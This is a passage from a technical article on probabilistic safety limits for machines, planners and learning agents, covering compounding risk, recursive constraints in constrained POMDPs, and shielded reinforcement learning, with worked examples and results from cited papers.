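Their solution compares each new plan with the old one. The new plan's safety probability from the present state must be at least a fraction γ of the old plan's. The old plan always passes this test, so the controller always has an acceptable plan. The safety probability of the whole mission is then at least the initial one multiplied by all the γs. If a 100-step mission starts at 0.995 and must keep at least 0.99, each of the 99 replannings can lower the remaining safety probability by about 0.005%. This preserves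 the bound from the initial state but does not limit the risk once the system reaches an unlucky state.

Other planners do enforce the limit later in the mission. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) describes an earlier algorithm that applies its risk limit from every belief in the planning tree except the final ones. Because the tree ends at a fixed depth, each check covers only the steps left before that depth.

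### Risk that compounds

The every-reachable-state bound applies for as long as the machine runs, but each check covers only the next T steps. For example, a machine might have one working state and one absorbing harm state. At each step, it moves from the working state to the harm state with probability 0.0001005, so its risk of harm over the next 100 steps is 0.01. That risk is the same however long the machine has been working, because it has only one working state. The machine meets all three requirements with T = 100 and p = 0.01.

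Now divide its life into windows of T steps, and let A_i be the event that it gets through window i without harm. By the chain rule of probability,

Pr(no harm in n windows) = Pr(A_1) · Pr(A_2 | A_1) · … · Pr(A_n | A_1, …, A_{n−1}).

A machine that has survived i − 1 windows is in some reachable non-harm state. If the every-reachable-state bound holds, the risk over the next window is at most p in each of these states, and so it is at most p on average over them. Every factor on the right is then at least 1 − p, which gives

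Pr(no harm in n windows) ≥ (1 − p)^n.

The proof does not require the windows to be independent. It uses the bound only in states where a window begins, so checking the machine once every T steps would give the same guarantee.

For the machine with constant risk, every factor is exactly 0.99 and the inequality is an equality. The probability of survival is 0.90 after ten windows and about one half after 69. After 1,000 windows it is 0.99^1000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵, so about one machine in 23,000 survives. A bound of 0.01 that holds in every state at every moment therefore permits almost certain harm over the machine's lifetime.

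### Whether the risk per step is really constant

For a machine whose risk falls with age, (1 − p)^n may be far too pessimistic. To find out whether it is, engineers need to know why the risk appears to fall, and failure records alone may not show this. Researchers have run into the same problem with AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure is the same in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should then complete about 80% of 20-minute tasks. Ord withdrew the suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because Gus Hamilton's analysis had found that the risk per minute fell for every model.

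*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that curves of success against task length cannot establish whether the risk of failure per minute falls during a task. If that risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks, the combined curve also looks like a falling risk, because most successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

The same thing can happen in a fleet of machines. Suppose 90% of the machines have a risk of 0.001 per window and 10% have a defect that raises it to 0.091. The average risk over the first window is 0.01, the same as for the machine above. But about 33% of this fleet survives 1,000 windows, compared with 0.004% if every machine had a risk of 0.01. The fleet's observed risk falls over time only because the defective machines drop out. Each defective machine exceeds a limit of 0.01 at every step.

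Repeated trials can help separate the two explanations. Zhao shows that if the risk is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. This assumes, among other things, that the runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao applied the idea to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For five frontier models in one release of the data, repeated runs agreed more often than they could if the risk were constant or falling. In another release, the result depended on how the human task times were obtained. Engineers could run a similar test on a fleet by repairing the machines that fail and seeing whether the same ones fail again.

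### From a lifetime limit to a limit per window

To keep the risk over n windows at or below q, it is enough that (1 − p)^n ≥ 1 − q, which means

p ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n).

For a lifetime risk of q = 0.01 over n = 1,000 windows, p must be at most 1.005 × 10⁻⁵. The simpler rule p = q/n gives 10⁻⁵ and never exceeds the exact limit.

Many control methods limit the probability, as seen from the start, that the system is in an unsafe state at each step. The rule becomes very conservative when applied to these probabilities. Wang and Gros note that adding them up ignores how strongly one step depends on the last. Suppose a valve jams on the first step with probability 0.01 and then stays jammed for the rest of a 1,000-step mission. The probability of being jammed is 0.01 at every step, so the sum is 10, although the risk for the whole mission is only 0.01. The windows in the chain rule avoid this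 double counting because each factor covers only machines that have not yet come to harm.

A limit of 10⁻⁵ per window also takes a lot of testing to demonstrate. Even if no test fails, engineers need about 300,000 windows, equivalent to 300 whole lifetimes, to show with 95% confidence that the risk per window is no higher than this. If the risk doesn't depend on age, they can save time by running many machines side by side for a short period. But if the risk does depend on age, such a test may be worthless, because 300,000 new pumps could all run for 100 steps without a burst seal.

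Engineers who know a system's equations of motion but not the distribution of its disturbances can use samples of those disturbances instead. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, use such samples to find a set of states inside the safe region. From every state in this set, the system stays in the set for one more step with probability at least 1 − ε. By the same chain rule, it stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.

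The theorem assumes that the dynamics are known and continuous and that the disturbances are independent draws from one unchanging distribution on a bounded set. The set of states is defined by a function h that must be linear in its m adjustable parameters. The result holds with confidence 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

(2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m).

With 15 parameters and 99.9% confidence, reaching ε = 0.01 takes about 4,400 samples. To bring the risk over 1,000 steps down to 0.01, ε must be about 10⁻⁵, which takes about 4.4 million samples.

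The multiplication is valid under two conditions. First, the system must stay in the certified set, not just in the safe region, because the guarantee doesn't apply to safe states outside that set. Second, the confidence must cover all the states in the set at once. Another guarantee in the paper holds with confidence 1 − δ for any one state chosen in advance, but according to the paper it does not directly extend to several steps. A random run may visit exactly the states where the samples were misleading.

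### Removing the deadline

The nested formula can limit lifetime risk directly if its inner "eventually" has no time bound:

P≥1[G(harm ∨ P≤p[F harm])]

As before, the formula covers the start state too, so the probability of ever coming to harm is at most p. The risk does not compound from one check to the next, because each check already covers the whole future.

Few machines can satisfy this formula. The pump and the machine with constant risk both fail it for every p below 1, because each eventually comes to harm with probability 1. In a finite chain, the risk of ever coming to harm can be below 1 only if the system can reach a state from which harm is impossible. Suppose instead that harm can be reached from every reachable state. Then there are a number of steps m and a probability c > 0 such that, from any reachable state, harm occurs within m steps with probability at least c. The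 probability of avoiding harm for nm steps is therefore at most (1 − c)^n, which tends to zero as n grows.

A similar result holds for many systems with infinitely many states. A set is absorbing if the system never leaves it once inside. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) includes the theorem that, for a closed and bounded safe region, the probability of staying inside forever is zero from every starting point if and only if the region contains no absorbing set. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) likewise connects the long-run probability of safety with the probability of reaching a set of permanently safe states.

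Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use this fact to certify safety. They first compute a set that the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance. They then use samples to certify a larger set of starting states from which the system reaches the first set within K steps, staying safe on the way, with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. The risk is zero once it arrives, so (1 − ε)^K is also a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. With ε = 0.001 and K = 10, this bound is 0.99.

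The assumptions about the dynamics, the samples and h are the same as in the finite-time theorem. The engineers must also know exactly which disturbances are possible, though they don't need to know how likely each one is. They need this because a refuge that is only almost safe gives no protection over an unlimited time. If the true risk there is one in a billion per step, the probability of staying safe forever falls from one to zero. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* makes the general point that a bound on a model's error over one step cannot usually be extended to an infinite horizon.

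For some systems, the risk of failure falls over time, and no strict refuge is needed. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) gives conditions under which the probability of failing after time T shrinks exponentially as T grows. An analyst can then choose T large enough to make that probability negligible, compute the risk up to T, and add the two.

### Stating both bounds

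Most machines have neither a refuge nor a risk that fades over time, but their service life is finite. For these machines, a limit on the probability of harm over the whole lifetime, measured from the start state, and a limit per window, measured from every state, do not imply each other. If both limits are 0.01, the machine with constant risk meets the limit per window but exceeds the lifetime limit, while the controller does the reverse.

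An engineer can require both in one formula. For a life of 1,000 windows of 100 steps each, it might be

P≤0.01[F≤100000 harm] ∧ P≥1[G(harm ∨ P≤0.001[F≤100 harm])]

The lifetime part limits how many machines in a fleet ever cause harm, which matters to an insurer or a regulator. The window part limits the danger to anyone standing next to a machine at any given time. On its own, the lifetime part would allow one machine in a hundred to enter a state in which harm is certain. The window part on its own would allow about 63% of the machines to cause harm at some point, since 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

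If the window limit were 10⁻⁵ or lower, the lifetime part would be redundant, but the engineer could not use any mode that is temporarily more dangerous. With both parts, such a mode is acceptable as long as it is rare or short. Suppose a machine has a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per window in normal operation and 0.001 per window while it waits for a repair. If it waits for an average of five windows over its life, its lifetime risk is at most 995 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 5 × 0.001, which is just under 0.01. The machine meets both limits, although its risk while waiting is 100 times what a window limit of 10⁻⁵ would allow.

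## A rover that drives into the rocky tunnel

Nobody chooses to put the controller into its degraded mode, but a program that plans a machine's actions can make dangerous states part of the plan. Such a program searches for the policy that earns the most reward while meeting a bound on the probability of harm. If the bound applies only at the start state and a dangerous action earns a high reward, the best policy may take that action in some runs and offset it with low risk in others. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a rover in a cave.

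### Planning with a cost limit

The rover cannot tell for certain whether the ground ahead is rocky, so its planning problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP with hidden states. After each action, the rover receives an observation, such as a sensor reading, and updates its belief by Bayes' theorem.

A *constrained* POMDP has costs as well as rewards. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

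V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ.

Here b₀ is the initial belief, V_C(b) is the expected total cost from belief b onwards, and ĉ is the limit. Many planners also discount future rewards and costs, multiplying those that arise t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

The probability of harm is a special case of expected cost. If the first harm costs 1, everything else costs 0 and there is no discounting, the expected cost of a run is the probability of harm. A limit on expected cost then bounds the probability of harm from the initial state over the whole mission. With discounting, the expected cost can be far below the probability of harm. If γ = 0.95, harm that is certain to occur in 100 steps has an expected cost of 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, which satisfies a limit of 1%.

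### The optimal policy drives in anyway

The cave has two tunnels. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but may be rocky, and driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. The limit on expected total cost is 5. The rover initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to rocks in A, and tunnel B is certainly clear. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

Suppose the sensor reports rocks in A. The belief in rocks rises to 0.8, so the expected cost of A is now 8, well above the limit, while B has a cost of 0. An optimal policy for the constrained problem still sends the rover into A, because the limit applies only to the average calculated from the start. The sensor was equally likely to report clear ground, which would have made the expected cost of A 2. The average is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

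Ho and colleagues give exact rewards for a simplified version in which the rover can either approach A and get a sensor reading or take another route from the start. Driving through A regardless of the reading has an expected reward of 12 and an expected cost of 5. The other route also costs 5 but earns only 10. Every policy that turns away from A after one of the readings, or chooses randomly between the two routes, also earns less than 12. The optimal policy therefore always drives into A. In half of the runs, it does so after a reading that indicates rocks, even though the expected cost is then 8 and another action would stay within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*.

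The p/q limit from the controller example also holds here. With a cost of 1 for hitting rocks, the starting risk is 0.5, so at most 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of runs can reach a belief with a risk of 0.8. The actual share is 50%. For the controller, the limit described how bad an unlucky fault could be, but a planner that maximises reward will take the risk the limit allows whenever that increases its reward.

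Some constrained problems have an optimal policy only if the planner may randomise. Suppose a rover chooses once between an action with a reward of 12 and an expected cost of 8, and an action that has no reward and no cost. If the limit on expected cost is 5, the best policy takes the first action with probability 5/8, for an expected reward of 7.5 and an expected cost of exactly 5. But once the first action has been drawn, the expected cost is 8, which exceeds the limit. Banning randomisation would not solve this problem in general, because the policy that always drives into tunnel A is deterministic.

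### Why replanning gives a different answer

Most planning algorithms rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which in its usual form states that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any point the plan reaches. This lets an algorithm settle the last decisions first and work backwards. This principle fails in the cave. Whether the rover may drive into A after a report of rocks depends on the cost of driving in after a report of clear ground, even though the rover already knows it did not get that report. If that cost were 3 instead of 2, the average would be 5.5 and the policy would break the limit.

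Suppose the rover makes a new plan after the report of rocks, with the same limit of 5. Tunnel A would now exceed that limit, so the new plan chooses the action that stays within it, which earns much less. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, the rover that replanned earned 6.12 on average, compared with 10 for taking the other route at the start. It approached A for a reward that its later plan gave up in half of the runs.

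Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, had already found that the only optimal policy of a constrained MDP with visible states can violate Bellman's principle, so hidden states are not the cause. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through his example. A system runs forever, some of its states are bad, and the expected share of time in bad states must be at most 0.125. With probability 0.5, the system goes to a region that it never leaves and where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states. Otherwise it arrives in a state y, where the planner chooses between action a, which leads to a reward of $10 per step, and action b, which leads to $20 per step but with 0.1 of the time in bad states. Choosing b would make the overall average 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, so the planner has to choose a. Yet if the system had started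 in y, b would have been within the limit.

The starting constraint is too strict in y and too lax in the cave. Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if each later state gets its own limit, set by what the other branches leave unused. In Haviv's example, the bad region uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the 0.125 allowed. Dividing the remaining 0.025 by the probability of reaching y gives a limit of 0.05 there.

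The same division produces very large limits in rare states. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person who may win the lottery wants to be broke for at most 0.3 of the time, on average. Losers who live carefully are broke for 0.2 of the time. If the chance of winning is ε, the limit for winners is 0.2 + 0.1/ε. With ε = 0.001 this is about 100, but the fraction of time spent broke cannot exceed 1, so the constraint no longer restricts winners, and the optimal policy is for them to squander the money. This happens because winning is so unlikely that whatever follows barely affects the average. They stress that it is not because winners can afford to spend more.

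Haviv proposes constraining every sample path, so that with probability one, the share of time the system actually spends in bad states is within the limit. A policy then satisfies the constraint at the start if and only if it satisfies it in every reachable state, and a path can no longer exceed the limit by being averaged with safer ones. In Haviv's example, however, no policy satisfies the new constraint, because half of all paths end in the bad region whatever the planner does. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the decisions can affect, which exempts the bad region and lets the planner choose b in y.

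A constraint on every path is too strict to be useful for a single harmful event. Each path either contains the harm or does not, so any limit below 1 rules out all risk. Ho and colleagues also consider worst-case constraints too conservative when states are hidden, and instead limit the *expected* cost after every history.

### An allowance that counts past risks

Let h_t be the history after t steps and b_t the belief it leads to. W(h_t) is the expected cost of the actions taken so far, with each action assessed by the belief at the time. The recursive constraint is

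W(h_t) + γ^t V_C(b_t) ≤ ĉ

for every history that the policy can produce. At t = 0 this is the original constraint.

An equivalent form is V_C(b_t) ≤ d(h_t), where d is the remaining allowance. The allowance starts at d(h₀) = ĉ, and after each action a_t the planner updates it by

d(h_{t+1}) = (d(h_t) − C(b_t, a_t)) / γ,

where C(b_t, a_t) is the expected immediate cost of the action. The division by γ converts the allowance to the next step's units, since the original limit gives later costs less weight.

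In the simplified cave, the rover has incurred no cost when the sensor reports rocks, so its allowance is still 5. The constraint therefore forbids driving into A, which would add a cost of 8. The best policy still allowed takes the other route from the start and earns 10. In the original cave, where B has no cost, the rover can still enter A after the sensor reports clear ground. It then hits rocks with probability 0.2, which is acceptable because the expected cost is only 2.

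If the planner treats the remaining allowance as part of the state, Bellman's principle holds again. Ho and colleagues also prove that the planner no longer needs to randomise. If any policy satisfies the recursive constraint, some optimal policy is deterministic, because every action a policy might pick at random has to fit the allowance by itself.

A modeller who uses this constraint for harm must assign the cost when the rover takes the risk. If the model assigns a cost of 1 only once the rover has visibly crashed, every history that ends in a crash has a total cost of at least 1, so for any ĉ below 1 the constraint forbids every policy that could ever crash. The same defect made the literal nested formula useless for small risks. Setting each action's cost to its probability of causing harm avoids this defect.

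### Two gambles or any number

Suppose each use of a shortcut causes harm with probability 0.004, the limit is 0.01, and there is no discounting. Under the recursive constraint, each use adds 0.004 to a running total. After two safe uses the total is 0.008, and a third would bring it to 0.012, so the rover has to stop at two. The risk from those two uses still counts toward the limit even though that risk has passed.

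The every-reachable-state bound with T = 1 lets the rover use the shortcut forever, because the risk over the next step is always 0.004. The risk compounds, as it did for the machine with constant risk, so the chance of surviving 1,000 uses is about 2%. A longer horizon makes the rover use the shortcut less often but doesn't stop it from doing so indefinitely. With T = 3, for example, the rover can use the shortcut on at most two of any three consecutive steps.

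Without a deadline, the bound becomes P≤0.01[F harm] in every state, which covers the whole future but does not account for the past. The difference shows up when something unlikely happens, for example if the rover has survived two gambles and then observes an event that had a probability of 0.002.

| Rule, with a limit of 0.01 | Gambles allowed in an ordinary run | Further gambles allowed after the unlikely event |
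|---|---|---|
| Limit on the whole mission, from the start only | 2 | Any number, even if harm becomes certain |
| Limit on the whole future, in every state | 2 | 2 |
| Recursive constraint | 2 | None |
| Limit on the next step, in every state | Any number | Any number |

The bound from the start state allows so much risk after the event because two gambles carry a total risk of 0.00798, and certain harm in one run out of 500 adds less than 0.002 to that total.

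These figures assume that the rover follows one fixed policy. If it replans after every gamble and resets the limit to 0.01 each time, even the first two rules let it gamble indefinitely, because each new plan allows two more gambles. To prevent this, the planner has to carry what remains of the limit into each new plan.

Whether survived risks should count depends on the purpose of the limit. They make no difference to a person standing next to the rover now, but they matter to an owner who wants to cap the total risk deliberately taken in any one mission, however lucky the mission has been so far.

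### What the recursive constraint cost in simulations

Ho and colleagues tested their algorithm, Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search (ARCS), on the simplified cave and three other kinds of problem. In Tunnels, three tunnels offer rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and contain rocks with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. In Tiger, an agent must avoid a tiger behind one of two doors and is penalized each time it listens. In RockSample, a standard problem, a rover on a grid decides which rocks to sample.

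CGCP, one of the algorithms compared with ARCS, finds near-optimal policies for the ordinary constrained problem. A version called CGCP-CL replans at every step, using the updated belief and the remaining allowance. The *violation rate* is the share of runs in which the remaining allowance falls below zero. A run can therefore count as a violation even if the tunnel is clear, and a rover can still hit rocks when the rate is zero.

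| Problem (cost limit) | CGCP: violation rate, reward | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave (5) | 0.51, 12.00 | 0, 6.12 | 0, 10.00 |
| Tunnels (1) | 0.50, 1.61 | 0.31, 1.22 | 0, 1.03 |
| Tiger (3) | 0.75, −1.69 | 0.14, −2.98 | 0, −5.75 |
| RockSample, 201 states (1) | 0.51, 10.43 | 0.78, 1.68 | 0, 6.52 |
| RockSample, 3,201 states (1) | 0.41, 11.98 | 0.18, 9.64 | 0, 11.77 |
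| RockSample, 12,545 states (1) | 0.36, 10.78 | 0.20, 11.17 | 0, 6.61 |

In Tunnels, CGCP's policy entered the most dangerous tunnel 51% of the time even after a report of rocks. ARCS never entered it and used the sensor to choose between the other two. Replanning lowered CGCP's violation rate in five of the six problems and raised it in the smallest RockSample problem. The rate fell to zero only in the simplified cave. A second algorithm for ordinary constrained problems, which mixes several policies, had violation rates of 0.49 in the simplified cave and 0.48 in Tunnels, so self-destruction is not specific to CGCP.

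The loss of reward is harder to interpret, because ARCS sometimes fails to find the best policy that its constraint allows. Ho and colleagues checked this by raising the cost limit to 1,000, which is too high to have any effect. In the simplified cave and Tunnels, ARCS then earned as much as a leading algorithm for unconstrained problems, so the losses there, about 17% and 36%, are probably due to the constraint itself. In the RockSample problem with 3,201 states, ARCS earned only 14.9, compared with 23.9 for the unconstrained algorithm, so the large loss in the biggest problem in the table may come mostly from the search rather than the constraint.

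When ARCS stops, its policy provably satisfies the constraint after every history and is as close to optimal as the user requested, but it may never stop, even if a suitable policy exists. It also scales less well than ordinary planners because it has to treat histories with the same belief but different allowances as separate cases. In the five minutes it was given on a RockSample problem with about 248,000 states, ARCS found only a policy that drives straight to the exit, though CGCP did no better.

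### The case for the average

In the simplified cave, an operator with 1,000 rovers incurs an expected total cost of 5,000 under either policy. The rovers earn a total reward of 12,000 if they always use tunnel A and 10,000 if they take the other route. If the operator cares only about total damage and total reward, always using tunnel A is the better policy, though Ho and colleagues call it self-destructive. It also meets the constraint, because its average cost is 5.

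Under the recursive constraint, adding a sensor can lower the best reward a rover is permitted to earn. Without a sensor, the belief in rocks stays at 0.5, tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5, and the rover may drive in and earn 12. With one, the best permitted reward falls to 10, because one of the two readings raises A's expected cost above the limit. Under the starting constraint, extra information can never lower the best permitted reward, since the planner is free to ignore it. Engineers who apply a limit after every history should therefore check whether leaving out a sensor would raise the permitted reward.

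However, the average is a poor guide when there is only one rover or when the harm falls on someone present at the time. If the rover loses its wheels after the operator reads "rocky", the runs in which the reading would have been "clear" do not make up for the loss.

### Later planners that look at every belief

ARCS computes its policy before the mission starts. Larger problems usually need a planner that works during the mission, simulating possible futures in a search tree. A common method is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and adjust the penalty until the plan meets the limit. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) note that a single penalty for the whole tree may suit none of its branches. The search finds plans that break the limit if the penalty is too low and needlessly cautious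 plans if it is too high. Their method gives each history its own penalty and passes the remaining allowance down the tree, using the same update as Ho and colleagues.

In a Tiger problem, this reduced the share of runs that ended over budget from 59% to 27%, but the average reward fell from −4.83 to −16.17. In a navigation problem, the share fell from 10% to 2% with little change in reward. In a carbon storage problem with a budget of zero, 90% of runs ended over budget with the new method and 80% with the old one. Stocco and colleagues explain that a single high penalty is enough when the budget is zero. Their method doesn't guarantee safety if the search stops early.

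Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, also object to constraints that apply only at the root of the search tree, because the robot then plans without anticipating the limits on its later plans. They credit Ho and colleagues with fixing this for expected costs. Their own constraint requires that, with probability one, every belief over the next L steps gives the robot at least probability δ of being in a safe place. It resembles the nested formula, with an outer probability of one and an inner threshold of δ. An earlier formulation of theirs used an outer probability of 1 − ε, which allows a small share of observation sequences to include unsafe beliefs.

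Each check in the 2024 planner concerns only the robot's current position. Before the next step, the planner rules out the possibility that the robot has already crashed, because the robot is still running. Later checks therefore don't count the risks the robot has already survived, and those risks can compound from step to step.

The planner deletes any action that leads to an unsafe belief in the tree and removes that action's contribution from the estimated values further up. If the search stops early, every action left in the tree is safe in the futures simulated so far. The method needs a limit on how far the robot can move in one step. Engineers often model motion errors with a normal distribution, which gives even very large errors a tiny probability, so without this limit every action would eventually lead to some unsafe belief.

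A sampled tree can miss the kind of rare branch that makes the two bounds differ. If an observation with probability 0.001 reveals a fault like the controller's degraded mode, 100 simulated observations will miss it about 90% of the time. Zhitnikov and Indelman add a check on the belief before the observation arrives, which covers all possible observations, but only as an average. If the robot has only a 10% chance of being safe after the rare observation and is certainly safe otherwise, its average chance of being safe is 0.9991, so the action passes a threshold of 0.99.

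## Learning agents checked in every state they visit

The rover's planner has a model of the cave before the rover sets off. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without a model and learns its policy by trial and error, guided by rewards. Because the policy keeps changing during training, engineers cannot certify it just once. They can add a *shield*, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that are too dangerous. To rule out harm altogether, early shields blocked every action that had any chance of leading to it. A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk, and its designer has to decide whether the limit on that risk applies only at the start or in every state.

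### Testing each action in a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, test every state the agent visits. A state passes if it has *Δ-bounded safety*:

P≥1−Δ[G≤n safe]

G≤n safe is true of a path if every state from now through n steps ahead is safe. The formula is therefore equivalent to P≤Δ[F≤n harm], where Δ corresponds to p and n to T. The n-step horizon restarts at every step.

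Their agent plays Atari video games and sees only the screen, so it has no list of states to check. It learns a *world model*, a neural network that compresses what the agent has seen and predicts what will happen next. The only human input is labels for unsafe situations, such as crashing a car. The agent trains a task policy to earn rewards and a separate safe policy to avoid violations, regardless of reward. At every step, the shield works as follows.

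1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates m futures in the world model. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the task policy for 15 steps.
3. The shield adds up the predicted cost of violations in each future. Further networks, called safety critics, estimate the costs beyond step 15, which extends the horizon to 30 steps. A future counts as safe if its total is below the discounted cost of one violation at step 30.
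4. If the share of safe futures is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the safe policy chooses the action.

The margin ε allows for sampling error. In the experiments, Δ was 0.1, ε was 0.09 and m was 512, so the shield overrode the agent if more than five of the 512 futures were unsafe. This is much stricter than the limit of 0.1. In a state with a true risk of 0.05, half the limit, about 26 of the 512 futures would be unsafe, so the shield would almost always override the agent. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, point out that a designer could instead subtract ε from the threshold, which would let through some states above the limit.

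### How many samples the guarantee needs

If the model is exact, the estimated share is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, as long as

m ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ).

With 512 samples and ε = 0.09, δ is about 0.0005. For a learned model, the requirement is

m ≥ (2 / ε²) · ln(2/δ),

which raises δ to about 0.25 for the same 512 samples. The theorem therefore gives only 75% confidence in any single check. For 95%, the shield would need 911 samples.

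The theorem also requires the learned model to be very accurate. In every state, the probability it gives to any set of next states must be within ε/n of the true probability, where ε/n is 0.003 for a horizon of 30 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give a formula for how many trials a model needs if it estimates each probability by counting transitions. Even for a simple grid with four actions and four possible next squares, the formula gives about 11 million trials of each action in each state to reach that accuracy with 95% confidence. They have no such figure for the neural network, although its training pushes it towards the true probabilities.

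A limit of 0.001 would require far more simulation. With ε = 0.0005 and an exact model, the formula gives about 7.4 million futures for every action at 95% confidence. A shield that approved an action only if no sampled future was unsafe would need about 3,000, since 0.999^3000 is just under 0.05. But it would block many actions that are within the limit.

### Results on five games

Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent once per game, for 10 million steps. They compared the shielded agent with the same agent without a shield and with a version that subtracts an adjustable penalty for violations from the reward.

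| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations by 97% in KungFuMaster but by only 21% in Enduro, where two older learning algorithms without shields had fewer violations than the shielded agent. The shield did not lower the scores. In Seaquest the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550, probably because avoiding violations also helps a player win.

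The shield clearly helps, but these counts are higher than one would expect if the limit were strictly enforced. Ten million steps contain about 333,000 windows of 30 steps. If the risk had been at most 0.1 in every state, no more than about 33,000 windows should have contained a violation. Enduro had 132,147 violations, although several may have fallen in the same window. One reason is that the world model, critics and safe policy all start untrained, so there are few guarantees early in training.

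Another problem is that the shield tests the task policy, but the agent follows a mixture of the task and safe policies. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) found that the two policies worked against each other when controlling simulated robots. The task policy steered towards a goal through an unsafe area, the safe policy braked, and the task policy then headed for the same area again. Penalising the task policy for unsafe plans made training more stable. After an override, the agent is sure to remain safe only if the safe policy has finished learning. So although the method checks the bound in every state the agent visits, it does not guarantee that the bound holds there.

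### Certifying whole episodes instead

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, use a limit that applies only from the start of an episode. In one of their tasks, an agent follows a randomly moving particle for 50 steps. It earns more by staying close, but it may collide with the particle only a fixed number of times. The requirement is P≥0.85[G φ], where φ means that the agent has not exceeded that number, and it must be met with a confidence of at least 0.98.

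They treat each episode as a biased coin toss and start by assuming that every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After s successes and v failures, the plausible values follow a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and the policy passes once 98% of that distribution lies above 0.85. If no episode fails, the policy passes after 24 episodes, because 1 − 0.85^25 ≈ 0.983.

The test needs a simulator but no learned model, and its result for a finished policy doesn't depend on the accuracy of any neural network. However, it establishes only the initial-state bound, averaged over random starting positions. The formula has no P operator inside the "always", so halfway through an episode the agent may be almost certain to exceed its allowance. The trained agent used this freedom: its success rate settled just above the required 0.85, and it collected more reward in the episodes that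 broke the constraint. Testing the every-reachable-state bound in the same way would require restarting the simulator from every state the agent can reach, including those it almost never visits.

### An action that is safe only once

Even with exact probabilities, an agent that applies a limit in every state may never settle on a policy. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows this with an agent that has only one decision to make.

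In state s1, the agent can go left, towards failure, or right, towards state s2. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. In s2 it has no choice of action, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to s1 with probability 0.7. The probability of ever failing must be at most 0.85. The agent loses one point per step and failure ends the episode quickly, so it prefers left whenever it can go left without exceeding the limit.

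To compare the two actions, the learner assumes that it will take an action once and then follow its current policy.

| Round | Current policy | Risk of left | Risk of right | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Left |
| 2 | Left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Right |
| 3 | Right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Left |

If the agent always goes right, its risk in s1 is 0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.59. Going left once and right from then on has a risk of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.59 ≈ 0.82, which is within the limit, so the learner switches to left. But the agent will then go left every time it returns to s1, so its risk x satisfies x = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × x, which gives x = 0.7/0.79 ≈ 0.89. That exceeds the limit, so the learner switches back to right, which makes left look safe again, and the learner keeps switching forever.

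An agent with memory could go left on its first visit to s1 and right on every later one, and its risk would never exceed 0.82. An agent able to choose at random could go left on 82% of its visits, for a risk of exactly 0.85. Lee and colleagues want a policy that depends only on the current state and is deterministic, so that people can explain what it does. The only such policy within the limit is to go right, and the learner keeps switching away from it.

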